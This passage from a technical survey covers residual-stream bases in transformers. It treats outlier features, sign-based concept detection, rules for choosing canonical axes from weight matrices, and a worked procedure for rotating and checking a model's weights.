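| Adam | One | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | One | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | One | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
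| OrthoAdam | One | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

OrthoAdam, which changes the axes in which Adam works, removes the outliers with almost no downside when all coordinates share one gain and softmax is modified. The outliers return if each coordinate has its own gain, as in most public models, or if softmax is unmodified. Separate gains single out the stored coordinates, so their effect makes sense. The effect of softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't depend on the residual stream's axes. In a longer GPT-2 run with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of all tokens after the first from about 142 to 20, but the first token's kurtosis stayed at 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam made no difference without the softmax change.

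Adam's dependence on the axes is therefore enough to produce outliers, but other design choices can contribute too. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports fewer outliers when each layer's addition to the stream is scaled down.

### A special axis need not stand for anything

Outliers show that the stored coordinates are statistically special, but not that they correspond to concepts. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input, so the fact that a value is extreme can't distinguish one token from another. Their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, also did just as well without outliers. With OrthoAdam and modified softmax, kurtosis for tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

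The kurtosis test can't detect whether a coordinate has meaning, because it compares the coordinates of one token with each other, while a coordinate's meaning depends on how its value changes across tokens. Shuffling the coordinates differently for every token would destroy any meaning they had but leave κ unchanged.

It also seems possible to choose where the special axes lie. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, drew a random basis before training a 12-layer model and added a loss term that pushed the stream in the earlier layers to have uncorrelated coordinates in that basis. Training aligned those layers with the chosen basis, and performance on downstream tasks didn't change. Alignment of this kind shows what the training procedure favoured, but it doesn't show that the task required those axes.

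Guda suggests statistical distinctness as the minimum evidence for calling part of the stream privileged. Guda's own candidate is also linked to behaviour. It starts from the unembedding direction of the token the model predicts and orders the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. Scrambling the most variable ones changed the generated text at the first or second token on average, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace changed it only after about 23 tokens. Part of that gap may arise because scrambling highly variable directions alters the stream more. Unlike the outliers on single coordinates, this structure would survive a rotation of the model, because the unembedding directions rotate with the stream.

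Outliers can still influence a canonical basis. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier coordinates. If one row of a write matrix is much larger than the rest, the matrix's leading output direction lies close to that row's coordinate. A rule that ranks directions by singular value may then put an outlier dimension from the original coordinates first. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compression, argues that the leading singular directions carry meaning and that only their extreme sizes are artefacts of the optimizer. The optimizer experiments it cites support the claim about sizes but don't test whether the directions carry meaning.

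### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *The Signs Were Always There*, arguing that the signs of the stored coordinates already carry concepts. They say one can detect a concept by checking which coordinates are positive and which are negative, without rotation or training. Their main tests used Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B.

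They ran every token in the vocabulary through each model on its own, after the usual start-of-text marker, and recorded the sign of every stream coordinate. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they chose 50 example tokens. If a coordinate is positive for a fraction p of the examples and a fraction q of all other tokens, its score is

(1 + |p − q|)/2

A score of 0.5 means the sign is unrelated to the concept, and 1 means it separates the concept perfectly. They kept the coordinates that scored at least 0.75, then rated each token by the share of those coordinates where the token had the concept's usual sign.

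The best single coordinate for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, compared with a 95th percentile of about 0.63 to 0.65 for random sets of 50 tokens. The combined rating gave an AUC above 0.998, where AUC is the probability that a random member of the concept outranks a random non-member. For Gemma, the AUC was 0.990 on examples that weren't used to select the coordinates. In untrained models with random weights, at most 11 of the 175 concepts had a coordinate that reached 0.75.

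Two further experiments tested whether the signs affect the output. In the first, Nalagatla and colleagues set every magnitude in the final stream to 1 and kept only the signs, which preserved 56–94% of top-five next-token accuracy. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced it to zero. In the second, they flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running. In 18 of 20 cases, this lowered the logits of the concept's words by about 5 to 24, compared with at most about 4 for the same number of random flips. The effect appeared only after they had flipped roughly 200 to 500 coordinates, so even this evidence ties a concept to a large group of coordinates rather than to a single axis.

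Forcing the signs towards a concept did not make the model write about it. The steering method instead summed the unembedding vectors of the concept's words, took the signs of the sum, and pushed the inputs of W_O in the middle layers towards that pattern. Over 48 trials per model, a language model judged 60–77% of the continuations to be both fluent and about the concept. The coordinates most useful for steering were almost unrelated to those most useful for detection.

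### Would a randomly rotated copy do as well?

Nalagatla and colleagues don't test this, and their controls don't settle it because none of them changes the axes. Comparisons with random example sets show that the tokens of a concept have something in common, and comparisons with untrained models show that it comes from training. Shuffling the signs points the residual stream in an unrelated direction, which would ruin predictions in any basis. Random flips compare one group of stored coordinates with another.

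A rotated copy should do fairly well. After a random rotation, two vectors at an angle θ have opposite signs on any given coordinate with probability θ/π. Two streams 60 degrees apart would therefore differ in sign on about a third of their coordinates, and with 2,560 coordinates the observed share would typically be within a percentage point or so of that. So counting matching signs gives an estimate of the angle in almost any basis. Keeping only the signs also preserves much of a vector's direction. After a random rotation, the cosine between a vector and its signs is about √(2/π), or 0.80.

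The paper's comparison with trained classifiers has the same limitation. A small neural network that could combine coordinates freely detected concepts no better than logistic regression, and Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that structure across coordinates adds nothing useful. But logistic regression already combines coordinates. It can learn a direction at any angle to the axes, so it would do equally well on a rotated copy. The result shows that a linear rule can separate the concepts, not whether they line up with the stored axes.

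Comparing the scores of the best single coordinates before and after a rotation would be a sharper test. If the scores fell towards the random level, the stored axes would have a real advantage. The comparison would have to account for outliers, which are a few coordinates with huge, nearly constant values. Each outlier affects only one sign in the stored coordinates, but a rotation spreads these values over all the coordinates, where they could fix most of the signs regardless of the token. Subtracting each coordinate's average over the vocabulary before taking signs would remove most of this effect, and the paper already does this when it searches for concepts without labels.

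In *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of this work, Nalagatla claims that the standard basis suffices for reading features, not that it is unique or optimal. The evidence fits that claim and gives no reason to avoid rotating a model.

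## Choosing the weight matrices that define the axes

Once the gains are folded in, every rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's output unchanged. A canonical-basis transformation therefore needs a rule for picking the rotation Q, and the main decision is which weight matrices to decompose. The abstract of *The Hidden Geometry of Transformer Weights* doesn't name the matrices behind its lossless realignment. Any choice would be lossless, so that property barely narrows down the axes.

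### Axes from a single matrix

The simplest rule takes the right singular vectors of one read matrix. With A = UΣVᵀ, it sets Q = V. The columns of V are also the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix

AᵀA = VΣ²Vᵀ,

which are the directions that AᵀA stretches or shrinks without turning. Since hᵀAᵀAh = ‖Ah‖², the Gram matrix records how strongly A responds to each direction in the stream. These axes suit the component that A belongs to, but other components may read quite different directions.

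A read matrix can also have too few rows to fix a full set of axes. In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix has 64 rows, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The matrix therefore maps a 704-dimensional subspace to zero, and any set of perpendicular directions in that subspace is an equally good choice of singular vectors. The MLP's read matrix has 3,072 rows, enough to fix all 768 axes.

For a write matrix B = UΣVᵀ, the matching rule sets Q = U, whose columns are the eigenvectors of BBᵀ. These axes describe what a component can add to the residual stream. An MLP generally reads and writes along different directions, so axes that simplify W_out usually won't simplify W_in.

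The unembedding matrix W_U has a row for every token, so its singular value decomposition defines all d axes and labels them with tokens. In W_U = UΣVᵀ, each column of V is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching column of U gives every token a score for that direction. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computes this decomposition in five lines of code without running the model. The leading axis stands out much more in some models than in others. The first singular value is 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

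The drawback of using W_U is that it reads only the final stream, and middle layers may pass information to each other along directions that barely affect that stream. The decomposition also counts each token once, however rare, so thousands of obscure tokens can shape the axes more than the few that make up most text.

### Axes from one head's QK or OV matrix

Let M = W_QᵀW_K = UΣVᵀ be a head's QK matrix. If the attending token has stream h and the attended token has stream g, the score is

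hᵀMg = σ₁(u₁ᵀh)(v₁ᵀg) + σ₂(u₂ᵀh)(v₂ᵀg) + …

A term is large when h has a large component along uᵢ and g has one along vᵢ. The u-directions generally aren't perpendicular to the v-directions, so Q can contain only one of the two sets, as with an OV matrix. Whichever set is used, one head of width 64 defines at most 64 axes.

QK directions are attractive because there is a theory of when they match features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) treat each token as a sum of features and consider a head trained to attend only when the attending token contains feature x₁ and the attended token contains feature y₁. They prove that u₁ is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁, where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the attending token. If those features are spread evenly, meaning that XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity, u₁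 is proportional to x₁.

Two features in a plane show what happens when the features are not perpendicular. With x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. The head has to respond to x₁ and ignore x₂, and this is the direction that does both. So the QK rule finds the best direction for detecting a feature, which may not be the direction that represents it. The two directions coincided in a toy model that Franco and colleagues trained with 20 features in 10 dimensions, because the two features that the head needed became perpendicular to all the others.

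RoPE complicates the rule, because the head then has a different QK matrix, W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, for every distance τ between tokens. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much this matters. Write P(τ) for the difference between the QK matrix at distance τ and the plain product W_QᵀW_K. Bento's ρ is the average of

‖P(τ)‖²/‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

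over the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. If ρ is small, the plain product describes the head well at all of these distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ tended to be low for induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). Axes from the plain product should therefore suit induction heads better than heads that track position.

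### Axes from many matrices at once

To take account of the whole model, one can add up the Gram matrices of many read matrices and use the eigenvectors of

G = A₁ᵀA₁ + A₂ᵀA₂ + …

The eigenvectors of G are the right singular vectors of the tall matrix made by stacking all the Aᵢ. Since hᵀGh is the sum of all the ‖Aᵢh‖², the first axis is the unit vector h that produces the largest total squared output. A write matrix B can be included by adding BBᵀ to G.

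Summing Gram matrices can produce axes that no component uses. Suppose one component reads the town map with (2, 1) and another with (1, 2). Their Gram matrices sum to a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), whose eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first axis lies halfway between the two read directions, 18 degrees from each.

Large matrices also dominate the sum. Dividing each Gram matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) gives every matrix the same total weight:

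S = A₁ᵀA₁/tr(A₁ᵀA₁) + A₂ᵀA₂/tr(A₂ᵀA₂) + …

This version matches the coupling coefficient that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses to estimate, from weights alone, which components can pass information to which. For a read matrix R and a write matrix W, the coefficient is C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖). If W is a single unit vector w, C² equals wᵀRᵀRw/tr(RᵀR), so wᵀSw is the sum of the squared couplings between w and all the readers. The first eigenvector of S is the direction that maximizes this sum.

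In *Geodesic Runtime Compression*, Stewart (2026) applies the unnormalized rule to one layer at a time, using the eigenvectors of W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V. Stewart wanted to compress attention without sample text, and the formula needs only the weights.

### Axes from activations

The main alternative is to run the model on text and find the directions along which the residual stream varies or extends most. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues sum hhᵀ over all tokens in a calibration dataset, where h is the normalized stream, and use the eigenvectors of the sum. They used text from WikiText-2 or from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Computing the rotations for Llama-2 70B took about 3.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

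Axes computed from weights describe what the components could respond to, which can differ a great deal from what the text actually produces in the activations. A layer may respond strongly to a direction that hardly ever occurs, and a large activation may lie along a direction that most layers ignore. Wang pooled the couplings of all the heads in a model to find a two-dimensional subspace important for induction, distinct from the subspaces that activation covariance and outlier dimensions pick out. Activations are the natural guide for compression, which aims to drop directions that the text rarely uses. They are less suitable for describing the model independently of any text, because different text can give different axes.

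### One basis for the whole model or one per layer

All the rules so far can produce either one Q for the whole model or a separate Q_ℓ for each layer ℓ. As in SliceGPT, separate rotations require an extra d-by-d matrix, Q_{ℓ+1}ᵀQ_ℓ, on each skip connection to convert Q_ℓᵀh into Q_{ℓ+1}ᵀh. In a model with d = 4,096 and 32 layers, changing the axes after every attention block and every MLP would add about 1.07 billion weights. SliceGPT offsets the added weights by deleting coordinates, but a transformation that keeps every coordinate leaves the model larger.

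Someone who only wants to inspect the model can avoid this overhead by running the original weights and computing Q_ℓᵀh separately, but the coordinates would still change meaning from layer to layer.

How much a shared basis loses depends on how similar the layers are. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the leading singular vectors of adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B. From one layer to the next, the query, key and two MLP input matrices read along similar directions, and the attention and MLP output matrices wrote along similar directions. The value matrices showed little similarity. In a small transformer they trained, the MLP gate matrices had an average cosine of 0.66 between neighbouring layers, whereas random directions in thousands of dimensions would average around 0.01.

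A cosine of 0.66 is far above chance, but it is still an angle of 49 degrees, and it applies only to the leading direction. Small rotations can also add up over dozens of layers. Oskin cites measurements that split the change between successive layers' residual streams into a rotation and a remainder, as evidence that the useful basis changes with depth. A shared basis is therefore a compromise, accepted because it lets one follow a coordinate through the whole model.

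### What makes a rule canonical

A rule is a function F that takes a model's weights and returns an orthogonal matrix Q. The earlier requirement, that the result not depend on how the model was rotated beforehand, then has an exact form. For every rotation R of the model,

F(rotated model) = RᵀF(original model),

apart from signs and ties. The axes rotate along with the model, so the rewritten read matrices come out the same, as they did in the earlier calculation with V, and so do the write matrices: (RᵀQ)ᵀ(RᵀB) = QᵀB.

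*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sets the same condition for any procedure F that extracts something from a model's representations. F must be equivariant, meaning that F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), where g is a change of coordinates and φ is a representation.

Gram matrices meet the condition. After the rotation, AᵀA becomes RᵀAᵀAR. If v was an eigenvector of the old matrix with eigenvalue λ, then

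(RᵀAᵀAR)(Rᵀv) = RᵀAᵀAv = λRᵀv,

so Rᵀv is an eigenvector of the new one, with the same eigenvalue. The same calculation works for BBᵀ, for sums of Gram matrices and for activation covariance. For QK and OV matrices, M becomes RᵀMR, and both sets of singular vectors rotate in the same way.

Rules that depend on individual stored coordinates, such as keeping the standard coordinates, fail the condition. Stewart's rule also fails, but only in the signs. It makes the entry with the largest absolute value in each eigenvector positive, so it leaves (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. If a rotation of the model carries this vector to (0.6, −0.8), the rule flips it to (−0.6, 0.8), and the coordinate along that axis changes sign.

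Many rules are canonical, and they give different axes. On the town map, the leading direction is at 27 degrees for the first component's Gram matrix, 63 degrees for the second's, and 45 degrees for their sum. Weighting the two matrices differently in the sum can give any angle between 27 and 63 degrees. A model's "canonical basis" is therefore ambiguous unless the rule is specified.

Nor does a canonical basis require the model to have learned anything. A matrix of random numbers has definite axes too, because with probability one its nonzero singular values all differ. The axes even come with a clear ranking. For a large random MLP read matrix with 4d rows and d columns, the largest singular value is about

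(√(4d) + √d)/(√(4d) − √d) = 3

times the smallest, although none of the axes stands for anything. What an untrained model lacks is agreement between its components. Wang shows that the expected C² between randomly oriented readers and writers is exactly 1/d, and finds randomly initialized models at that level.

### A filter on rules: the other symmetries

Other changes besides rotating the residual stream leave a model's output the same. Factors can be moved between the query and key matrices in a head, or between the value and output matrices, and some MLP neurons can be rescaled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* states as a general principle that any quantity altered by a function-preserving change of the weights is a property of the parameterization, not of the model. So the matrix that defines the axes should stay the same under all the model's other symmetries.

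Take a head without RoPE in a two-dimensional stream, with W_Q = W_K = I. Then W_QᵀW_Q = I, which stretches every direction equally and so has no preferred axes. Now change the weights to W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K = diag(½, 1). The score between streams h and g is still

(2h₁)(½g₁) + h₂g₂ = h₁g₁ + h₂g₂,

so the head attends exactly as before. But W_QᵀW_Q is now diag(4, 1), which has definite axes and ranks one above the other. Stretching the queries along (1, 1) instead, and shrinking the keys to match, would have put the axes at 45 degrees.

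Replacing W_Q with GW_Q turns W_QᵀW_Q into W_QᵀGᵀGW_Q. If the rows of W_Q are independent, a suitable G can make any set of perpendicular directions in their span right singular vectors of GW_Q. The head's function therefore determines the row space of W_Q, but not the axes within it. RoPE restricts G, but G can still scale each pair of coordinates by its own factor, which is enough to change the axes.

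Adding more matrices doesn't solve the problem. In the example, W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K changes from diag(2, 2) to diag(4.25, 2). Dividing each term by its trace cancels a factor that multiplies the whole matrix, but not factors that differ between directions. In three dimensions, again starting from identity matrices, G = diag(2, 1, 1) changes the normalized sum from a multiple of the identity to diag(0.78, 0.61, 0.61).

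The QK and OV matrices pass the filter because G cancels inside each product. In the example, the QK matrix is the identity before and after applying G, so it correctly gives no preferred axes. In a model with RoPE, each matrix W_QᵀR(τ)W_K also passes.

Real models store paired matrices with unequal norms. *Same Function, Different Gradients* checked eight public checkpoints and found that equalizing these norms took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Multiplying a matrix by 0.837 multiplies its Gram matrix by 0.70, which moderately changes its share of a sum of Gram matrices. Some quantization methods also deliberately move scale between paired matrices, so they can change the Gram matrices even before rounding the weights.

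A rule based on separate factors can be repaired in two ways. The first is to balance the factors. If M = UΣVᵀ is the QK matrix of a head without RoPE, the balanced factors are W_Q = Σ^½Uᵀ and W_K = Σ^½Vᵀ. Then W_QᵀW_Q = UΣUᵀ, so the repaired rule gives the singular vectors of the QK matrix. The second is to keep only the subspace, replacing W_QᵀW_Q with the projection W_Qᵀ(W_QW_Qᵀ)⁻¹W_Q. One head's projection gives equal weight to all directions in its subspace, but a sum over many heads can have distinct eigenvectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses such projections to compare heads, so that a few strongly stretched directions don't dominate. Wang objects that this discards how strongly a head uses each direction, which is a loss if the axes are meant to be ranked by importance.

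MLP matrices need less correction. Reordering the neurons reorders the rows of W_in, which leaves W_inᵀW_in unchanged. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input row aᵢ and any bias by a positive factor c, and dividing its output column bᵢ by c, changes W_inᵀW_in but not the MLP's output. One can instead use the sum of ‖bᵢ‖²aᵢaᵢᵀ over all neurons, in which the factors cancel. The same weighting works for W_up in a gated MLP.

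Two kinds of adjustment to the output matrix W_U can change its decomposition without changing the model's predictions. The first is halving a column of W_U while doubling the matching final gain. The gains must therefore be folded into W_U before the decomposition, but Miyashita decomposes the matrix as stored. The second is adding the same vector to every row of W_U, which shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average row from every row before the decomposition removes this ambiguity. This could matter in practice, because a large component shared by all the rows would by itself produce a dominant first singular value like the one in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

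Biases can cause a similar problem. *Beyond Components* folds them into the QK matrix by appending a constant 1 to the residual stream. Without RoPE, a key bias adds the same amount to all of an attending token's scores, so it has no effect on attention but still changes the singular vectors of the extended matrix. Those vectors also have d + 1 entries, so they can't be used directly as columns of Q.

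| Matrix that defines the axes | Axes it can fix | Under the model's other symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| W_QᵀW_Q, W_KᵀW_K, W_VᵀW_V or W_O W_Oᵀ of one head | Up to the head width | Changes |
| QK or OV matrix of one head | Up to the head width, in two versions | Unchanged |
| W_inᵀW_in, GELU or SiLU, no gate | All d | Unchanged |
| W_inᵀW_in with ReLU, or W_upᵀW_up | All d | Changes, unless output norms weight the rows |
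| W_gateᵀW_gate with SiLU | All d | Unchanged |
| W_UᵀW_U | All d | Unchanged, once gains are folded in and the average row is subtracted |
| Sum of W_QᵀW_Q, W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V | Up to all d | Changes |
| Activation covariance of the stream | Up to all d | Unchanged, but depends on the text |

The filter removes some rules but leaves many. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a QK and an OV matrix, and each matrix has two sets of singular vectors. That gives 576 partial sets of axes that pass, before counting the MLPs, the output matrix or any weighted sum. Axes from an untrained model pass just as easily. With so many candidates, someone who tries a few dozen and keeps the most readable will probably find some readable axes by luck, so it is better to choose the rule before looking at the axes.

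## Carrying out the rotation and checking it, with a worked example

Once someone has picked the matrices that define the axes, the rotation takes one multiplication per weight matrix, but preparing the model needs more care. Much of the working code comes from quantization (storing weights and activations in fewer bits), where engineers rotate the residual stream to spread out its outliers. They use random or trained rotations instead of singular vectors, but the other steps are the same.

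### The procedure

1. Load the model in 32-bit precision or higher, run it on a few short texts and save the logits.
2. If the embedding and unembedding share one matrix, make two separate copies.
3. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean from every column of the embeddings and write matrices, and from every write bias. Add Aβ to the bias of each read matrix A, creating a bias where there was none. Then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm in the code.
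4. Multiply each read matrix by the gains of the normalization layer before it, so that A becomes A·diag(γ), and set those gains to one. In a model that had LayerNorm, also subtract its own mean from each row of the result.
5. Compute Q from the prepared matrices in 64-bit precision. Sort its columns by descending singular value and fix their signs.
6. Replace the embeddings W_E with QᵀW_E, each read matrix A with AQ, each write matrix B with QᵀB, each write bias b with Qᵀb, and the unembedding W_U with W_U Q. Leave the biases of the read matrices and the unembedding alone.
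7. Run the new model on the same texts and compare the logits.

The whole rotation is merged into the weights, so running the model takes no extra computation. *PrismQuant* (2026) notes the same of the shared rotation in its quantization method.

Step 2 is necessary only because of the final gains. Rotation alone would leave the embedding and unembedding matrices tied, since QᵀW_E and W_U Q are still transposes of each other. AIMET, Qualcomm's model-compression toolkit, stops with an error if the two matrices are still tied.

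The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, has functions for the folding and centring in steps 3 and 4. Subtracting the row means does not change the output, because the centred stream has no component along the all-ones direction, but it can change the singular vectors. Without it, the axes would partly reflect A's effect on a direction that never occurs in the stream.

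Leaving mean subtraction in the code after the rotation changes the model's output, which is why step 3 switches to RMSNorm. The switch is easy to forget because subtracting the mean does nothing once the weights are centred, but the rotation can make the mean nonzero again. For example, the point (1, −1) has mean 0, but on axes turned by 45° its coordinates have magnitudes 0 and 1.41, so their mean has magnitude 0.71.

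Gemma and Qwen3-Next models store each gain as an offset w from one and multiply by 1 + w. The module *llmcompressor.modeling.offset_norm* in vLLM's compression library handles these models. For them, step 4 has to fold in 1 + w and reset w to zero instead of one. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream. No neighbouring matrix can absorb this normalization's gains, because the normalization separates them from the write matrix, so the rotated model would have to apply the full d-by-d matrix Qᵀdiag(γ)Q there.

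One workable way to set the signs in step 5 for a read matrix is to make the largest entry of each output direction uᵢ positive. Unlike Stewart's rule, this convention gives the same signs however the model was rotated beforehand, because rotating the stream changes V but not U. No sign convention solves the separate problem of nearly equal singular values.

### A case with two coordinates

In this example, the stream has two coordinates and the read matrix is A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Since A(1, 1) = (3, 3) and A(1, −1) = (1, −1), the singular values are 3 and 1, with axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the columns of Q.

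For h = (3, 1), the original model computes

Ah = (2·3 + 1·1, 1·3 + 2·1) = (7, 5).

On the new axes, h becomes

Qᵀh = ((3 + 1)/√2, (3 − 1)/√2) = (2.83, 1.41).

Its squared length is 8 + 2 = 10, the same as 9 + 1 before, so RMSNorm would divide by √5 in both cases. The rotated matrix is AQ = [[2.12, 0.71], [2.12, −0.71]], and it gives

- 2.12·2.83 + 0.71·1.41 = 6 + 1 = 7
- 2.12·2.83 − 0.71·1.41 = 6 − 1 = 5

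The outputs are the same, but the first coordinate now contributes 6 to both, and the second sets the difference between them.

Now suppose the normalization layer has gains (1, 2), so it doubles the second coordinate before A reads it. Leaving out the division by √5, A receives (3, 2) and returns (8, 7). Folding the gains into A doubles its second column:

A·diag(1, 2) = [[2, 2], [1, 4]]

This matrix returns (8, 7) directly from h. Its Gram matrix is [[5, 8], [8, 20]], with eigenvalues (25 ± √481)/2, or 23.47 and 1.53. The singular values are their square roots, 4.84 and 1.24. The axes are (0.40, 0.92) and (0.92, −0.40). The leading axis has turned from 45° to about 67°, towards the coordinate with the larger gain.

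On these axes, h is (2.11, 2.36) and the rotated matrix is [[2.63, 1.04], [4.07, −0.67]]. The squared length of h is still 10, and multiplying the matrix by h gives (8, 7) again, up to rounding.

Folding therefore affects which axes the decomposition finds, even though it leaves the output unchanged. The split between gains and weights is arbitrary. For example, A with gains (1, 2) computes exactly what [[2, 2], [1, 4]] computes with gains (1, 1). Decomposing the stored read matrix without folding gives a leading axis at 45° in the first model and 67° in the second, while folding first gives 67° in both.

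Comparing logits can't reveal this mistake, because any rotation gives the same logits. If we fold the gains but rotate with the old 45° axes, the matrix becomes [[2.83, 0], [3.54, −2.12]], which also returns (8, 7). But its columns, which should be perpendicular, have a dot product of −7.5. We can check for this by computing QᵀAᵀAQ from the folded A and confirming that it is diagonal, with the squared singular values in descending order. If the axes come from a sum of Gram matrices, we use that sum in place of AᵀA.

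### Precision

Q must be orthogonal to keep the outputs the same, and it must contain accurate singular vectors to produce the axes the rule specifies. Low precision can harm either property. In the SliceGPT paper, Ashkboos and colleagues compared eigenvectors computed in 64-bit and 32-bit precision. With 30% of the coordinates deleted, Llama-2 70B had a perplexity of 5.42 using 64-bit and 8.75 using 32-bit, against 3.32 for the intact model (lower is better). OPT 66B hardly changed, with 9.95 using 64-bit and 9.99 using 32-bit.

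Those figures overstate the danger for a transformation that deletes nothing. Slicing needs Q to put the least important directions last. If the model keeps every coordinate, an inaccurate but orthogonal Q makes the axes slightly wrong but doesn't harm the output. The comparison doesn't show whether Q lost accuracy or orthogonality.

If Q is orthogonal, every entry of QᵀQ − I should be close to zero. If any entry isn't, a QR decomposition, which splits a square matrix into an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one, can repair Q. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition to keep a rotation orthogonal while training it.

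Decomposing A directly is more accurate than decomposing the Gram matrix AᵀA. Forming AᵀA squares the singular values, so in 32-bit arithmetic, directions with singular values below about 1/4,000 of the largest can't be distinguished from rounding error.

Saving the rotated model can also introduce rounding error. vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling* folds in higher precision, then converts the weights back to their original type. If that type is bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the conversion can change each weight by up to about 0.4%, because the rotated weights generally don't fit the format exactly as the original ones did. QuaRot (Ashkboos et al.) accordingly states that rotation preserves the output "assuming sufficient precision". For interpretability work, it is simplest to keep the rotated copy in 32-bit.

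### How close the logits should be

In the tests of permitted changes described earlier, Sweeney used a threshold of about 10⁻⁴ for the largest difference in any logit. Two of the seven models slightly exceeded it, so it is an order of magnitude rather than a strict limit. The threshold also comes from signed permutations, which don't round any weights. Because a dense rotation does round them, about 10⁻³ seems a fairer tolerance in 32-bit arithmetic. That is still roughly 10,000 times smaller than the error that unrotated write biases caused in the same tests.

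For a borderline result, the best test is to repeat the whole procedure in 64-bit precision. A difference due to rounding will shrink by several orders of magnitude, while one due to a mistake in the algebra will stay about the same.

The comparison should cover every logit, because one can match by coincidence. In the example with gains (1, 2), applying the gains along the 45° axes without folding them in first gives (8, 4) instead of (8, 7), so the first output is still correct. If the unembedding has been centred, as the last section recommended for axes taken from W_U, the comparison should use log probabilities, because centring changes the logits but not the log probabilities, and a mismatch in the logits is then not necessarily an error.

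### Finding a mistake

If the logits disagree, three choices of Q help locate the fault. With Q = I nothing rotates, so a failure means the mistake is in the folding or centring. A diagonal Q with random entries of 1 or −1 tests whether every matrix and bias was rotated, but doesn't detect unfolded RMSNorm gains. A dense random rotation tests the folding, centring and rotation together.

Comparing the two models layer by layer also helps. Neuron activations and attention patterns should match directly, and multiplying the new residual stream by Q should recover the old one. If there is a mistake, it is usually next to the first mismatch.

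| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Gains not folded | Q = I and random signs pass, a dense rotation fails |
| Gains folded but not reset to one | Even Q = I fails, because the gains act twice |
| Final gains folded into a tied matrix | Even Q = I fails, and the streams differ before the first layer |
| Tied matrix rotated twice | Q = I passes, but otherwise the streams differ before the first layer |
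| Write bias not rotated | Q = I passes, random signs fail from the layer with that bias |
| Mean subtraction left in the code | Q = I passes, random signs fail from the first normalization |
| Q in place of Qᵀ for one matrix | Q = I and random signs pass, a dense rotation fails from that matrix |
| Q computed before folding | All logits match, but QᵀAᵀAQ is not diagonal |
| Too little precision | Small differences that build up with depth and shrink in 64-bit |

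In the worked example, suppose a layer adds b = (1, 0) to the stream. On the 45° axes this should become (0.71, 0.71). If it is left as (1, 0), it points along the first new axis, which is (0.71, 0.71) in the old coordinates, so the layer pushes every token in the wrong direction by the same amount. TransformerLens can create such a bias in a model that didn't have one, by moving the value biases of a layer's attention heads into one output bias. This is valid because each head's attention weights add up to one. The new output bias has to be rotated, even though the value biases did not.

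Storage conventions cause another kind of error. The formulas here treat vectors as columns, but TransformerLens stores a head's read matrix as the transpose of A, so Qᵀ has to multiply it from the left. Embedding tables usually have one row per token and need Q on the right. Libraries that stack all heads often have square attention matrices, so multiplying on the wrong side raises no shape error.

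A test on the first example would also fail to detect using Qᵀ in place of Q, because that Q is symmetric. The Q in the folded example is also symmetric with the signs used here. Reversing one of its axes, say to (−0.92, 0.40), makes Q differ from Qᵀ, so a test would detect the mistake.

### Steering vectors, adapters and sparse autoencoders

Anything defined in the stream's old coordinates has to rotate along with the model. A steering vector s, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, becomes Qᵀs. A probe, which detects a property by measuring the stream along a direction w, uses Qᵀw instead of w.

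Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a task. In the common LoRA method, an adapter adds a product FE to a weight matrix, where E has few rows and F has few columns. For a write matrix, F becomes QᵀF and E stays the same. For a read matrix, the gains matter as well:

(A + FE)·diag(γ)·Q = A·diag(γ)·Q + F·(E·diag(γ)·Q)

E becomes E·diag(γ)·Q, and F stays the same. If an adapter trained on the original model is only rotated, it will be wrong wherever the gains differ from one.

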